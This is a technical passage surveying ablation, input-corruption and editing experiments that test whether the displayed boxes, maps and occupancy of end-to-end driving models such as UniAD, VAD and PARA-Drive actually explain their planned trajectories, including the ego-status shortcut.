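A smaller set of ablations covers the planner. Removing the planner's attention over the bird's-eye-view grid slightly lowered the average L2 error, from 1.10 metres to 1.05, but raised the collision rate from 0.88% to 1.03%. UniAD can therefore learn to plan almost as well without this attention, which is its most direct way to bypass the boxes, although a version that has it may still rely on it. The occupancy correction reduced collisions from 0.73% to 0.53% and raised the L2 error by about 7 centimetres. This comparison needs no second network, because the correction runs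 only while the car drives.

Jiang and colleagues ran similar tests on VAD, whose full version had an average L2 error of 0.72 metres and a collision rate of 0.22%. When the planner had no access to the map queries, the error was 0.86 metres and the collision rate 0.29%. When it had no access to the queries for other road users, they were 0.82 metres and 0.26%. Both kinds of query seem useful to the planner, but the test set has only about 6,000 frames, so the 0.04-point difference in collision rate in the second test amounts to two or three frames.

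More surprisingly, removing VAD's three planning constraints, which apply only during training, raised the collision rate to 0.28%. By this measure, the constraints improved safety at least as much as letting the planner attend to other road users.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a version of VAD whose map module produced a shaded map instead of lines, while the planner still received the map queries. With the boundary and lane-direction penalties off in both versions, the collision rate was 0.39% with shading and 0.26% with lines. The planner uses only positions from the map module's drawing, so most of the difference probably comes from how each drawing task shaped the queries during training.

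### How a module can help without being read

When several modules share an encoder, training adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce each module's errors. Training a module to draw boxes around pedestrians therefore makes the shared features better at separating pedestrians from lamp posts. The planner uses the same features, so it benefits even if it never receives the boxes.

The two invented models show how badly an ablation can mislead. Both plan to cover 21 metres in three seconds with the pedestrian ahead and 30 metres on an empty road. Suppose engineers either delete the box in the finished model or retrain the model with no box module at all. These are possible outcomes:

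| | Finished model, box deleted | Model retrained without a box module |
|---|---|---|
| Chain model | 30 m | 21 m |
| Fork model | 21 m | 30 m |

In the chain model, the box determined the plan. The retrained network still brakes as well as before, because it can learn to detect pedestrians without the box from recordings of human drivers braking for them. In the fork model, the box had no effect on the plan, but training on labelled boxes had taught the encoder to recognize pedestrians. Without that training, the new network does not brake for them. An engineer who looked only at the right-hand column would wrongly conclude that the box controlled braking in the fork model but not in the chain model.

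### PARA-Drive and the planner that reads no other module

Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024), in *PARA-Drive*, found both effects in real networks. They added or removed individual connections in UniAD and retrained it after each change. They also corrected the collision test. Under UniAD's scoring, the human drivers' recorded paths appeared to hit something in 0.38% of cases, because the test ignored the car's heading and used half-metre grid cells. That figure fell to zero when they used finer cells and a box turned to match the car's heading. The new test also counts pedestrians.

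Removing UniAD's link from mapping to forecasting and its occupancy correction reduced the average L2 error from 0.83 to 0.53 metres and the collision rate from 0.40% to 0.13%. Removing the correction alone reduced the collision rate to 0.16%, whereas the UniAD team had found the opposite effect with the older scoring. Weng and colleagues report that the correction often produced zigzag paths near groups of objects. The predicted occupancy would still have correctly explained those zigzags, so a module's output can be a faithful explanation even when the module makes the driving worse, and a module that lowers the score may still strongly influence the decisions.

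Weng and colleagues then cut the planner's last link to the forecasting module, so the planner received only the grid and the navigation command. They removed one training task at a time from this version. The last column gives the share of planned positions outside the lane that the human driver used.

| Tasks trained alongside planning | L2 error | Collision rate | Outside the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
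| Mapping, forecasting and occupancy | 0.57 m | 0.20% | 1.20% |
| No mapping | 0.53 m | 0.16% | 3.03% |
| No occupancy | 0.82 m | 0.64% | 4.43% |
| No forecasting | 0.86 m | 0.60% | 4.49% |

The collision rate tripled when occupancy or forecasting was missing from training, even though none of these planners reads the output of any other module. The benefit of training those modules can only have reached the plan through the grid. The increase in collisions therefore doesn't show that the modules' outputs inform the plan, which is how ablations are usually read. The mapping row shows that conclusions also depend on the metric, since mapping looks slightly harmful by L2 error and collisions, and only the lane measure shows that it helped the planner.

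When Weng and colleagues left out occupancy but reconnected the forecasting queries to the planner, the collision rate dropped to 0.14%, lower than with all three tasks and no such connection. Whether the retrained planner needs occupancy therefore depends on what other inputs it has.

Weng and colleagues' finished model, PARA-Drive, runs mapping, forecasting, occupancy and planning in parallel on the shared grid, with no connections among them. After training, an operator can switch off everything except the encoder and the planner, which makes the model 2.77 times as fast as UniAD. This cannot change the plan, because the planner takes no input from the other modules. Weng and colleagues suggest running those modules only when someone needs a display, a safety check or an interpretation.

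PARA-Drive is thus a deliberately built version of the fork model. It had fewer collisions than UniAD (0.17% against 0.40%) and a lower L2 error (0.56 metres against 0.83). With the same image network, its detection, mapping and occupancy were about as accurate as UniAD's, so its display would look equally convincing. Weng and colleagues say that the model gains speed without compromising interpretability. That is true if interpretability means seeing what the network can detect, but the display cannot show why the car braked.

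The result also weakens the UniAD team's case for connecting the modules. UniAD's version with separate branches did badly, but PARA-Drive, which also has separate branches, did better than the full UniAD. The earlier failure may have come from details of that version rather than from the lack of connections.

### Several routes to nearly the same plan

In another set of experiments, Weng and colleagues removed the grid and gave the planner one other source of information about the scene, either as a readable output or as the queries behind it.

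| What the planner receives besides the command | L2 error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.66 m | 5.88% |
| Boxes from forecasting | 1.10 m | 0.97% |
| Queries from forecasting | 0.54 m | 0.14% |
| Drawn map | 1.59 m | 1.22% |
| Map queries | 0.58 m | 0.20% |
| Drawn occupancy | 3.26 m | 1.85% |
| Occupancy queries | 0.78 m | 0.38% |

The planner that receives only boxes has a hard bottleneck, so one could trust its boxes as a record of the information it had about the street. But it collides about seven times as often as the planner that receives the queries. This directly supports the UniAD team's engineering argument, since the queries clearly carry useful information that the boxes omit.

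A planner whose only information about the street came from the map queries collided no more often than the one given the whole grid. This is surprising because these queries are supposed to represent lanes and crossings. They may also contain some information about nearby vehicles, or most of the test scenes may not require information about other vehicles. On the same test, AD-MLP, a small network that gets the car's motion and past path but no images, matched PARA-Drive's L2 error. *DriveTransformer* (2025) objects that PARA-Drive's open-loop experiments cannot reflect actual planning ability, and Weng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

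*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) describes UAD, a model that goes further than PARA-Drive and drops detection, tracking, mapping, forecasting and occupancy. UAD divides the bird's-eye-view grid into 90 wedges around the car and learns to predict whether each wedge contains an object. The training labels come from an existing image detector, so nobody has to draw 3D boxes by hand. The model also learns to predict how each wedge's features will change, and the planner takes the queries for the wedges as input.

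Under UniAD's scoring, UAD had an average L2 error of 0.90 metres and a collision rate of 0.19%, against 1.03 metres and 0.31% for UniAD and 1.22 metres and 0.43% for VAD. Part of the advantage came from an unrelated change, extra training on rotated scenes. Without that training, UAD's collision rate was 0.32%, about the same as UniAD's, even though UAD has none of the modules that the UniAD ablation seemed to show were needed. In closed-loop tests on long routes in the CARLA driving simulator, UAD scored 71.63 out of 100 and VAD scored 30.31.

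UAD does need some training about objects. When trained only to imitate human drivers, it had an L2 error of 3.18 metres and a collision rate of 2.43%. Adding the wedge task alone reduced these to 1.00 metre and 0.71%. A planner evidently benefits from learning where things are, but boxes and map lines are only one way to teach it, and they were chosen partly because people can read them.

The developers then added a detector for three-dimensional boxes, so that a commercial system could check the plan for collisions. Driving did not improve, with an L2 error of 0.93 metres and a collision rate of 0.25%. They infer that the model had already encoded the spatial information it needed. Adding the detector gives UAD a display much like UniAD's, but a passenger could not tell from the display that the car drives just as well without the detector.

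### How much detail should the planner receive?

All the PARA-Drive results and most of the others so far come from open-loop tests. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* considers such tests limited evidence of safe driving when they measure only distance from a human path. Two studies from 2026 retrained models and tested them by having them drive in the CARLA simulator. Both used Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes, each built around one difficult situation. The benchmark's *driving score* combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions.

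Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, started from PARA-Drive's layout and kept object detection as the only extra training task, after the others had brought no demonstrable gain in early closed-loop tests. They then varied how much of the grid the planner received, and at what resolution. With all 100 by 100 cells, the driving score was 66.86. Hiding the cells far to the left and right raised it to 72.40. Merging the remaining cells in blocks of four by four, which left 375 vectors, raised it to 82.62. With blocks of five by five it fell to 66.44, presumably because too much information was lost. While the driving score rose by nearly 16 points, from 66.86 to 82.62, the open-loop error fell only from 1.45 to 1.43 metres.

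In one comparison in this study, Holtz and colleagues used the network trained with the full grid and hid the outer cells only while it drove, without retraining it. Its score rose to 71.79. Since the network was otherwise unchanged, the planner must have been using those cells, and using them lowered its score. The higher scores of the retrained versions do not show what the original network relied on.

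Holtz and colleagues suspect that the planner had memorised visual landmarks from the training routes. Its attention peaked sharply at distant cells, many of them hidden from view or irrelevant. If they are right, a detailed grid lets a planner act on cues that the detector's boxes and lane lines don't show, even when those boxes and lines look sensible. Coarser features carry fewer such cues but are no easier to interpret. The gain was also much smaller on NAVSIM, a benchmark of real recordings, where removing the merging step lowered a score of about 87 by one point.

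### The same perception with a different planner

*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) kept perception almost constant and changed the planner. It connected PLUTO, a planner that normally receives the true positions of road users and lanes from the simulator, to VAD's camera-based perception. The combined model, PLUTO-VAD, had a driving score of 61.37, compared with 44.31 for VAD itself. Models with nearly the same perception can thus drive very differently, and the quality of their bounding boxes is of little help in predicting which will drive better.

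The researchers tried to find the cause by converting PLUTO-VAD into VAD step by step. Removing a branch that proposes reference lines along the route lowered the score to 60.01. Feeding the forecasting module's features into the planner, as VAD does, lowered it to 58.39. Drops this small may be noise, since Holtz and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.0 points across repeated runs on the same benchmark. At least in this experiment, connecting forecasts to the planner did not visibly improve the score.

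Changes inside VAD mattered more. Predicting each position directly instead of its displacement from the previous one raised its score from 44.31 to 47.48. Giving the planning error more weight in training and not passing low-confidence queries to the planner raised it further, to 56.38.

The last of these changes also matters for explanation. In the original VAD, an object detected with too little confidence to be displayed could still affect the plan. The revised planner attends only to objects and map elements with a confidence of at least 0.5, so a display with the same cut-off would show all those that could have influenced the plan through attention, but not which of them did.

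*Bench2Drive-Plan* also tested whether a readable description of the street omits anything a planner could use. The researchers added a front camera image to five planners that already received the true state of the scene. The image brought no consistent gain in the simulator, but three of the five planners improved on NAVSIM, one of them from 64.14 to 71.02. Real streets apparently contain useful cues that a list of objects, lanes and signals misses, so an explanation made of boxes and lines may be less complete on the road than it looks in simulation.

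Replacing VAD's perception with the true state of the scene raised its score by only 4.5 points, to 48.76. The researchers take this as evidence that true inputs offer no large advantage over learned perception in this setting. PLUTO supports that reading, because it lost only 3.4 points when it switched to VAD's perception. But VAD's gain would also be small if its planner made little use of other road users' positions. Comparing driving scores from separately built models cannot show which explanation is right. To find out, a researcher would have to alter what one trained VAD registers about a single pedestrian and see whether the plan changes.

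## Corrupting the cameras or the speed reading of a trained model

Damaging one of a trained network's inputs is the simplest way to intervene on it and requires no access to its internals. Li and colleagues did this to VAD in the study that introduced BEV-Planner. Their results are the best-known reason to doubt that accurate boxes and lane lines explain a model's plans on nuScenes.

Li and colleagues took the official version of VAD whose planner receives ego status. Without retraining it, they changed either the camera images or the speed reading, then scored the readable outputs as well as the plan. In the table, the detection score rates the boxes and the map score rates the lane lines and boundaries, both out of 100. The curb collision rate, which they introduced, is the share of plans that run into a road boundary.

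| Change to the input | Detection score | Map score | L2 error | Collision rate | Curb collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 47.0 | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Simulated rain | 29.1 | 13.0 | 0.45 m | 0.29% | 2.89% |
| Blank images | 0 | 0 | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed halved | 45.5 | 47.0 | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed raised by half | 45.5 | 47.0 | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% |
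| Speed set to zero | 45.5 | 47.0 | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

### Blank images and nearly unchanged plans

Blank images made VAD's boxes and map lines useless, but its plans were on average only 9 centimetres further from the human driver's path. Halving the speed reading instead increased that distance by 2.82 metres, although the boxes and map lines were as accurate as with the correct speed.

These figures measure distance from the human drive, not from the model's original plan, but they still put limits on how far the plan moved. Removing every image moved it by at most 0.83 metres on average, because the plans with and without images were on average 0.37 and 0.46 metres from the same human path. By the same reasoning, halving the speed reading moved the plan by at least 2.82 metres on average, at least three times as far.

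With blank images, all of VAD's readable outputs failed at once, but the average plan hardly changed. Correct boxes, map lines and forecasts therefore can't have been necessary for the plan on most nuScenes frames.

An output can affect the planner's decision even when the planner does not need it. Suppose a pedestrian's query and a falling speed reading would each be enough to make the planner brake. The planner would still brake if either one were removed, so braking with blanked images does not show that it ignored the images when they were available.

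The images clearly mattered in some frames. Across the 5,119 frames that Li and colleagues scored, blanking the images raised the number of plans that hit another road user over the full three seconds from about 34 to 62, and the number that hit a boundary from about 259 to 396. The 28 additional collisions with road users may come from a few situations, because neighbouring frames are half a second apart and look much alike. The more than 100 additional boundary collisions are less likely to come from so few.

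Average L2 error is a poor way to find such cases. If 99 plans in 100 were unchanged and the error of the hundredth grew by 9 metres, the average would also rise by 9 centimetres. The average therefore can't distinguish a planner that hardly uses its cameras from one that depends on them heavily in rare cases.

The curb collision rate can also be misleading. VAD gets its best curb collision rate in the table when the speed reading is zero, because a car that plans to stand still doesn't leave the road. The same plans have the worst collision rate, probably because the recorded traffic behind the car keeps moving and drives into the space the stopped car would occupy.

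### Why the speed reading is enough

Li and colleagues also trained Ego-MLP, a small network that receives the car's speed, acceleration, turning and navigation command but no images. Its average L2 error was 0.35 metres, slightly lower than VAD's 0.37, but its collision rate was higher, at 0.37% against 0.33%. Li and colleagues adapted Ego-MLP from AD-MLP, the model in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, leaving out the car's past path because a human driver, not the model, had produced it.

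A blind network does so well partly because most of the recordings are uneventful. Straight driving makes up 73.9% of nuScenes, and a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed has an L2 error of 0.83 metres, compared with 1.25 metres for a version of VAD that has cameras but no ego status.

The recorded motion also contains part of the answer. When a human driver notices a pedestrian and starts to brake, the acceleration reading changes before the manoeuvre is over. A model that receives this reading can predict the rest of the manoeuvre by continuing it:

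pedestrian → human driver brakes → ego status → plan

Researchers call this the *ego-status shortcut*. A model that uses it will brake for pedestrians in recordings, and its display may correctly show each one, but it brakes because the speed readings show that the human driver noticed something and began to brake. Once the model drives the car itself, no human brakes first, so the readings don't contain this hint.

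*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) found the shortcut in a planner that had no view of the current traffic. The planner still stopped at crosswalks and red lights in some recordings, but in most of those cases the car's recorded motion at the start already indicated braking.

The more directly a model receives ego status, the lower its L2 error. Li and colleagues compared versions of three camera-based models.

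| Average L2 error | No ego status | Ego status in the bird's-eye-view module | Ego status there and in the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 1.03 m | 0.66 m | 0.46 m |
| VAD | 1.25 m | 0.72 m | 0.37 m |
| BEV-Planner | 0.55 m | 0.46 m | 0.35 m |

BEV-Planner with full ego status matched Ego-MLP exactly, so on this measure its cameras added nothing. It also trained much faster than the version without ego status. Its bird's-eye-view features were most active close to the car and often behind it, whereas those of the version without ego status were most active ahead. Li and colleagues suspect that the version with ego status learned almost nothing useful from the images.

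Speed is still a reasonable input. A car moving at 5 metres per second can't follow a plan made for 10, so a good planner should plan a shorter path when the speed reading halves. VAD's errors are consistent with a planned distance proportional to the reading. They are almost equal when the reading is 50% too low and 50% too high, and nearly twice as large when it is zero.

VAD did not use its images to correct the false speed reading, although successive frames show how fast the car is moving. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes the same weakness in vision-language models that answer questions about driving scenes. When the researchers supplied a false speed for the car, the models' answers became worse than chance, and giving them five frames instead of one hardly helped.

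Whether ego status helps or harms a planner depends on how the planner was trained. In closed-loop tests in *DriveMLP* (2026), adding ego status lowered the score of a planner trained to imitate recordings from 61.25 to 54.76, but raised the score of one trained by closed-loop reinforcement learning from 78.79 to 90.38. This fits the idea that the shortcut comes from imitation, because during reinforcement learning the readings result from the planner's own earlier actions.

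### VAD without the speed reading

The version of VAD that planned well with blank images had ego status in its planner. Li and colleagues repeated the test on a version trained without ego status, and blank images raised its average L2 error from 1.25 to 4.33 metres and its collision rate from 1.09% to 7.63%. The same architecture therefore depends heavily on its cameras when it has little other input. Whether VAD's boxes could explain its plans depends on the trained version, and a developer can change the answer by adding one input.

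Losing the images barely changed this version's overall curb collision rate, which went from 3.82% to 3.81%. Li and colleagues found that the rate rose from 9.13% to 17.6% in turns but fell from 3.05% to 1.69% on straight stretches, because there the model defaulted to cautious plans to go straight ahead. The two effects cancelled out in the average because the navigation command is to go straight in 87% of the test frames.

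BridgeAD, the planner in *Bridging Past and Future* (2025), also depends on its camera images. On nuScenes, it has an L2 error of 0.59 metres and a collision rate of 0.09%. These rose to 2.76 metres and 1.83% with blank images, and to 0.68 metres and 0.22% with only the front camera, so the front camera supplied most of what the planner needed from the images. According to *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, BridgeAD keeps ego status out of its bird's-eye-view encoder. This may be one reason it differs from VAD.

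A model can also rely on different inputs for steering and speed. Cercola and colleagues found that removing the car's recent motion from Alpamayo-1.5's input changed the speed plan about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, while the cameras mattered more for steering.

A large change in the plan is weaker evidence about explanations than no change. If the plan stays the same when every box fails, the planner did not need the boxes. If the plan changes, the planner may have relied on the boxes, or it may have used the images without going through the boxes, as in the fork model.

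### A map that helps only in turns

Straight roads also distort conclusions about individual readable outputs. BEV-Planner has no map module, and without ego status its curb collision rate was high, at 4.26%. Li and colleagues therefore retrained it with a map task modelled on UniAD's. For a fair comparison, they also trained a version that started from the same map-trained weights but did not learn the map task alongside planning.

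Compared with that version, the map task worsened the two usual scores, raising the L2 error from 0.52 to 0.96 metres and the collision rate from 0.42% to 0.89%. A developer who followed those scores would have removed the map. Only the curb collision rate improved, from 3.71% to 2.60%.

Li and colleagues then compared the original BEV-Planner with the version that had the map task, separating the frames by navigation command. On straight stretches the map task raised the collision rate from 0.40% to 0.91%, but in turns it reduced the rate from 2.25% to 0.78%. Turns make up only 13% of the test frames, so this improvement amounts to about 18 fewer colliding plans over three seconds. The pattern is plausible because the car's current motion doesn't show where the road goes in a bend. On a straight road the car can do well by continuing as before, and lane lines may interfere with planning.

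As in PARA-Drive, the map task may have helped only by improving the shared features. Still, the result suggests that researchers who want to know whether a displayed map influences a plan should test on bends, where a map would be useful for planning.

*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) used a test set of 240 cases, split equally among left turns, right turns and straight stretches, so a planner gains less by continuing as before. Replacing the camera frames with black ones raised the error at the end of the planned path more than removing the navigation target did.

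### Hiding the hazard

Blank images are also unlike anything in VAD's training data, so its response to them may reveal little about how it normally plans. The simulated weather partly reduces this problem, because those images still show a street and the L2 error stayed at 0.44 to 0.45 metres. But the weather also left some of the boxes intact, and the average still covered thousands of frames in which little was happening.

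In *Hidden Hazards*, Guo and Song (2026) addressed both problems by damaging only part of the image. They selected 691 nuScenes scenes with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist less than 35 metres ahead and close to the path the human driver then took. They made two versions of each scene, one with simulated glare or lens dirt over this road user and one with the same damage moved to the far side of the image, at the same height and strength. Both versions look about equally unnatural, so a difference between the plans should come mainly from what the damage hides.

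The tests covered three driving VLAs: AutoVLA, Qwen-Drive and Impromptu-VLA. Hiding the hazard changed their plans, but the same damage elsewhere did not. With the hazard hidden, AutoVLA and Impromptu-VLA kept their speed or increased it, and AutoVLA's plans collided more often. This would be expected if the visible road user had been keeping the car's speed down. Qwen-Drive slowed down instead, perhaps because it learned in training to drive cautiously when part of the view is missing.

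AutoVLA and Qwen-Drive use three earlier camera frames as well as the current one. When Guo and Song damaged only the current frame, safety hardly changed, so an investigator who tested only that frame could wrongly conclude that the plan wasn't based on the camera images.

AutoVLA receives the car's speed and acceleration as well as images, and its plans still depended on the hazard. Having ego status as an input therefore doesn't prevent a model from using its cameras when something is in the way. Guo and Song did not test VAD. VAD's average change with blank images was small, but the model might still have responded to the hazard in the few frames that had one. The rise in its collision rate suggests that it did in at least some of them.

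Like erasing a pedestrian from a video, hiding the hazard doesn't reveal whether its influence on the plan passed through any readable output.

### Wrong speed readings in harder tests

*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* repeats the speed test on VAD and extends it to NAVSIM and the closed-loop Bench2Drive. On NAVSIM, the model plans once from a recorded frame. A simulation then follows the plan for four seconds while other road users repeat their recorded movements, and scores it out of 100 for safety, progress and comfort. This study's version of VAD started with a higher L2 error than Li and colleagues' version, and its description mentions ego status only in the bird's-eye-view encoder.

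| Speed reading | nuScenes L2 error | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 m | 81.2 | 44.35 |
| Halved | 3.05 m | 78.5 | 41.22 |
| Raised by half | 3.22 m | 67.9 | 22.78 |
| Zero | 5.54 m | 51.5 | 14.63 |
| 100 m/s | 14.93 m | 22.1 | 6.14 |

Halving the speed reading multiplied the L2 error by five but lowered the score on each of the other benchmarks by only about three points. L2 error penalises any departure from the human drive, and a plan that is too short is often still safe. Raising the reading by half gave nearly the same L2 error but halved the driving score on Bench2Drive, presumably because plans that are too long lead to collisions. L2 error therefore shows that the speed reading affects the plan, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is.

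Setting VAD's speed reading to zero cut its driving score by two-thirds in a simulator, even though its cameras still worked and the model had many chances to replan.

Two models designed to rely less on ego status also changed their plans a great deal. *AdaptiveAD*, from the same study, keeps ego status out of the part of the network that detects objects and lanes. A speed reading of zero raised its nuScenes L2 error from 0.47 to 4.08 metres. In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a version of VAD to discount misleading correlations, and its error rose from 0.54 to 4.80 metres. The error of their comparison model, the smaller version of VAD, rose from 0.74 to 6.94 metres. The redesigned models' errors grew by roughly 30% less in metres, but all of these models' errors grew about ninefold. It is hard to say how much of this is a fault, because a good planner should also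 respond to its speedometer, and neither study estimates how strongly it should.

AD-MLP, which did well on nuScenes, fails on harder tests. *Bridging Past and Future* reports that on Bench2Drive it completed none of the routes successfully and had an open-loop L2 error of 3.64 metres, compared with 0.91 for VAD. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which tests five models on difficult and varied scenes, AD-MLP had the highest L2 error and drove the worst. Images are therefore nearly useless on nuScenes partly because of the dataset itself.

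Newer benchmarks have not removed the problem entirely. Löwens and colleagues took DrivoR, a camera-based planner, and replaced its view of the current scene with stored features from earlier drives at the same place. These features contain the road layout and perhaps how busy the place usually is, but not the vehicles and pedestrians present now. The researchers then briefly trained the planner on such features.

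| What DrivoR receives | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Ego status and cameras | 93.7 | 61.0 |
| Ego status and memories of earlier drives | 91.1 | 34.7 |
| Ego status only | 72.9 | 11.6 |

On NAVSIM, a planner that could not detect any current road users lost less than three points. It drove more cautiously where traffic was likely, and caution is usually enough to avoid a crash for four seconds. It did much worse on Bench2Drive, where the routes are longer and force the car to deal with other traffic. The car also starts from rest there, so the planner can't infer anything from its initial speed.

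Löwens and colleagues also ran safety tests with artificially inserted road users in RealEngine, a photorealistic simulator. DrivoR scored 53.8 with cameras, 39.2 with ego status alone and 28.1 with memories. In this test, it therefore did worse with memories of the usual road than with no information about the road.

Löwens and colleagues retrained the planner for its memories, so these figures don't show how much the original DrivoR uses its cameras. They do show that a developer can't cite a score of 93.7 on NAVSIM as evidence that a model acts on the pedestrians in its display, because a model with no information about those pedestrians can score 91.1.

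### Measuring reliance on each object

Blanking all the cameras cannot show which of 30 displayed boxes affected the plan. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a finer test, called physics-grounded causal auditing, which removes one object's query at a time from a trained planner and measures how far the plan moves. The test then compares this influence with a separate estimate of whether the object could physically affect the car.

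In its basic form, their causal reliance score for an object is

score = I × (1 − ρ)

Here I is the object's influence divided by that of the most influential object in the frame, and ρ is its physical relevance. Relevance ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on the detection confidence, the object's type, whether it overlaps the car's path and how soon it could collide with the car. A high score means that the object influences the plan more than its physical relevance justifies. The full formula also raises the score of objects whose influence varies with weather, road or time of day.

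Suppose a parked van well away from the road has an influence of 0.8 and a relevance of 0.05. Its score is 0.8 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.76, which exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so the audit flags it. A car directly ahead with an influence of 1 and a relevance of 0.8 scores zero, because a further rule sets the score to zero for every object with a relevance of at least 0.6.

Real recordings have no labels for which objects a planner should ignore, so Guo and colleagues first checked the score on 400 generated scenes. They used simple simulated planners with deliberate faults, such as braking for mailboxes. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged objects that were truly faults with the share of faults the method found. A perfect method gets 1.

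| Simulated planner | F1 of the causal reliance score | F1 of influence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Weak built-in faults | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Standard | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Strong built-in faults | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Responds mainly to real hazards | 0.75 | 0.39 |

Influence alone does badly because a planner should respond strongly to a car directly ahead. The physical estimate distinguishes that response from braking for a mailbox. But the simulated planners were easy test cases because their faults involved objects clearly off the road, which the physical estimate can recognise.

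Guo and colleagues audited only one real planner, SparseDrive, which works from object queries much as VAD does. They used 81 nuScenes frames with about 50 objects each. Removing a physically relevant object changed the plan by a relative 0.046 on average, more than nine times the 0.005 change from removing an irrelevant one. This result is more favorable to SparseDrive's display than Li and colleagues' was to VAD's, although removing a single relevant object still had a small effect.

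Guo and colleagues also report that the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by 0.048 on average, about as much as a typical relevant object. This comparison is uneven because it sets the largest of many values in each frame against an ordinary average, and among dozens of objects, one will often have an unusually large effect. A fairer comparison would use the most influential relevant object in each frame.

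The score has a similar weakness. It divides by the largest influence in the frame, so some object always has an influence of 1, even when no object changes the plan much. On an otherwise empty road, where speed determines nearly all of the plan, the audit could flag a harmless parked car. The physical estimate can also be too strict, since a careful driver may slow down beside a parked van in case someone steps out from behind it.

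Removing the flagged objects raised SparseDrive's average L2 error only from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. Guo and colleagues conclude that L2 error cannot show a change in what a planner relies on. Li and colleagues' results support that view, but the small increase may also mean that the flagged objects had little influence on the plan. The method needs only a planner's object queries and its output, so it would also work on UniAD and VAD, but Guo and colleagues leave those audits to future work.

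## Replacing or editing the intermediate results

Feeding VAD blank images removed its boxes and map lines and barely changed its average plan, but it also removed all other information from the cameras. A more direct test, the one that distinguished the chain model from the fork model, is to keep the camera images unchanged, edit the box or the query behind it, and see whether the plan changes.

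### UniAD's occupancy correction

*Planning Oriented Autonomous Driving* sets out the steps of UniAD's occupancy correction, which moves the plan by construction. The occupancy module estimates which grid cells each road user will cover at each moment, and UniAD merges these estimates into one map per moment, in which every cell is either occupied or free. An optimiser then searches for the trajectory τ with the lowest cost:

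cost(τ) = λ₁ ‖τ − τ̂‖ + λ₂ Σₜ D(τₜ, Oₜ)

Here τ̂ is the planner's original trajectory, τₜ is the position planned for time t, and Oₜ is the occupancy map for that time. The first term keeps the new trajectory close to the original. The second adds a penalty for each occupied cell within 5 metres of the planned position:

D(τₜ, Oₜ) = Σ exp(−r² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

where r is the distance to the cell. The supplement sets λ₁ and σ to 1 and λ₂ to 5. The penalty for a cell falls quickly with distance, from 0.24 at 1 metre to 0.05 at 2 metres. If a single occupied cell lies 1 metre to the left of a planned position, the lowest cost is about half a metre further right. A car covers dozens of cells, so it has a stronger effect.

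If the occupancy map is empty, the second term is zero and the optimiser returns the original trajectory. An engineer can therefore run the optimiser with and without the map on any frame, and the difference between the two trajectories is exactly what the map contributed at this step. So predicted occupancy is a faithful explanation of the correction, though not of the original trajectory.

Li and colleagues switched the optimiser off and on in the official version of UniAD, without retraining it.

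| UniAD | L2 error | Collision rate | Curb collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the correction | 0.66 m | 0.62% | 1.72% |
| With the correction | 0.77 m | 0.51% | 7.83% |

The correction reduced collisions with road users by about 18% but more than quadrupled the rate of plans that hit a road boundary. Li and colleagues attribute this to the cost function, which penalises closeness to other road users but not to the edge of the road.

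Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, examined UniAD's plans for turns in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that renders photorealistic images from recordings of real drives. The planner's own trajectories were smooth, but the optimiser often moved a single position by more than a metre. No term in the cost links neighbouring positions, so the optimiser can move one without moving those on either side. It also doesn't use the drivable area that UniAD displays. Among the plans with such a large shift, the optimiser moved 4.6% off the displayed drivable area and only 0.6% back onto it. The kinks caused by these shifts were as common in turns that UniAD completed as in turns that it failed, so they probably don't explain the failures.

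A faithful link between a readable output and the plan can thus make driving worse. Weng and colleagues found that this link increased collisions, so whether it helps at all depends on the scoring. Li and colleagues left the correction out of their other UniAD results, which makes sense for studying the learned planner, but without it no readable output is certain to act directly on the car's plan.

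### A textbook planner on UniAD's outputs

Another way to test readable outputs is to give them to a different planner. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, kept UniAD's trained network unchanged and replaced only its final plan, using sixteen hand-written planners based on standard robotics methods. These planners received UniAD's tracked objects, forecasts, predicted occupancy and drivable area, along with the car's own motion and the navigation command. They had no access to the grid or the queries, so their only information about the street came from UniAD's readable outputs.

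Each planner combines one method for choosing a path with another for choosing how to drive along it. The best one searches for a path that a car can physically follow around stationary obstacles, then optimises steering and speed over the next three seconds. It compares the car's planned position at each moment with the forecast position of every moving road user at the same moment.

Look tested the planners in HUGSIM on 436 scenarios, most of which contain cars the simulator added to the recorded street. The score, out of 100, combines route completion with collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 and the best textbook planner scored 41.8. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher than UniAD's and seven scored lower, so access to the readable outputs did not by itself guarantee a better score.

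| Inserted car | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 26.6 | 45.4 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 |
| Driving in the same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 |
| Steering at the test car | 13.9 | 12.9 |

UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner did so in 13. In one scenario, with the car 20 metres ahead, UniAD's planner drove into it after four seconds, while the textbook planner went around it on the left. Look's version of UniAD's planner includes the occupancy correction, which lets one readable output push the plan away from other cars, but it still crashed.

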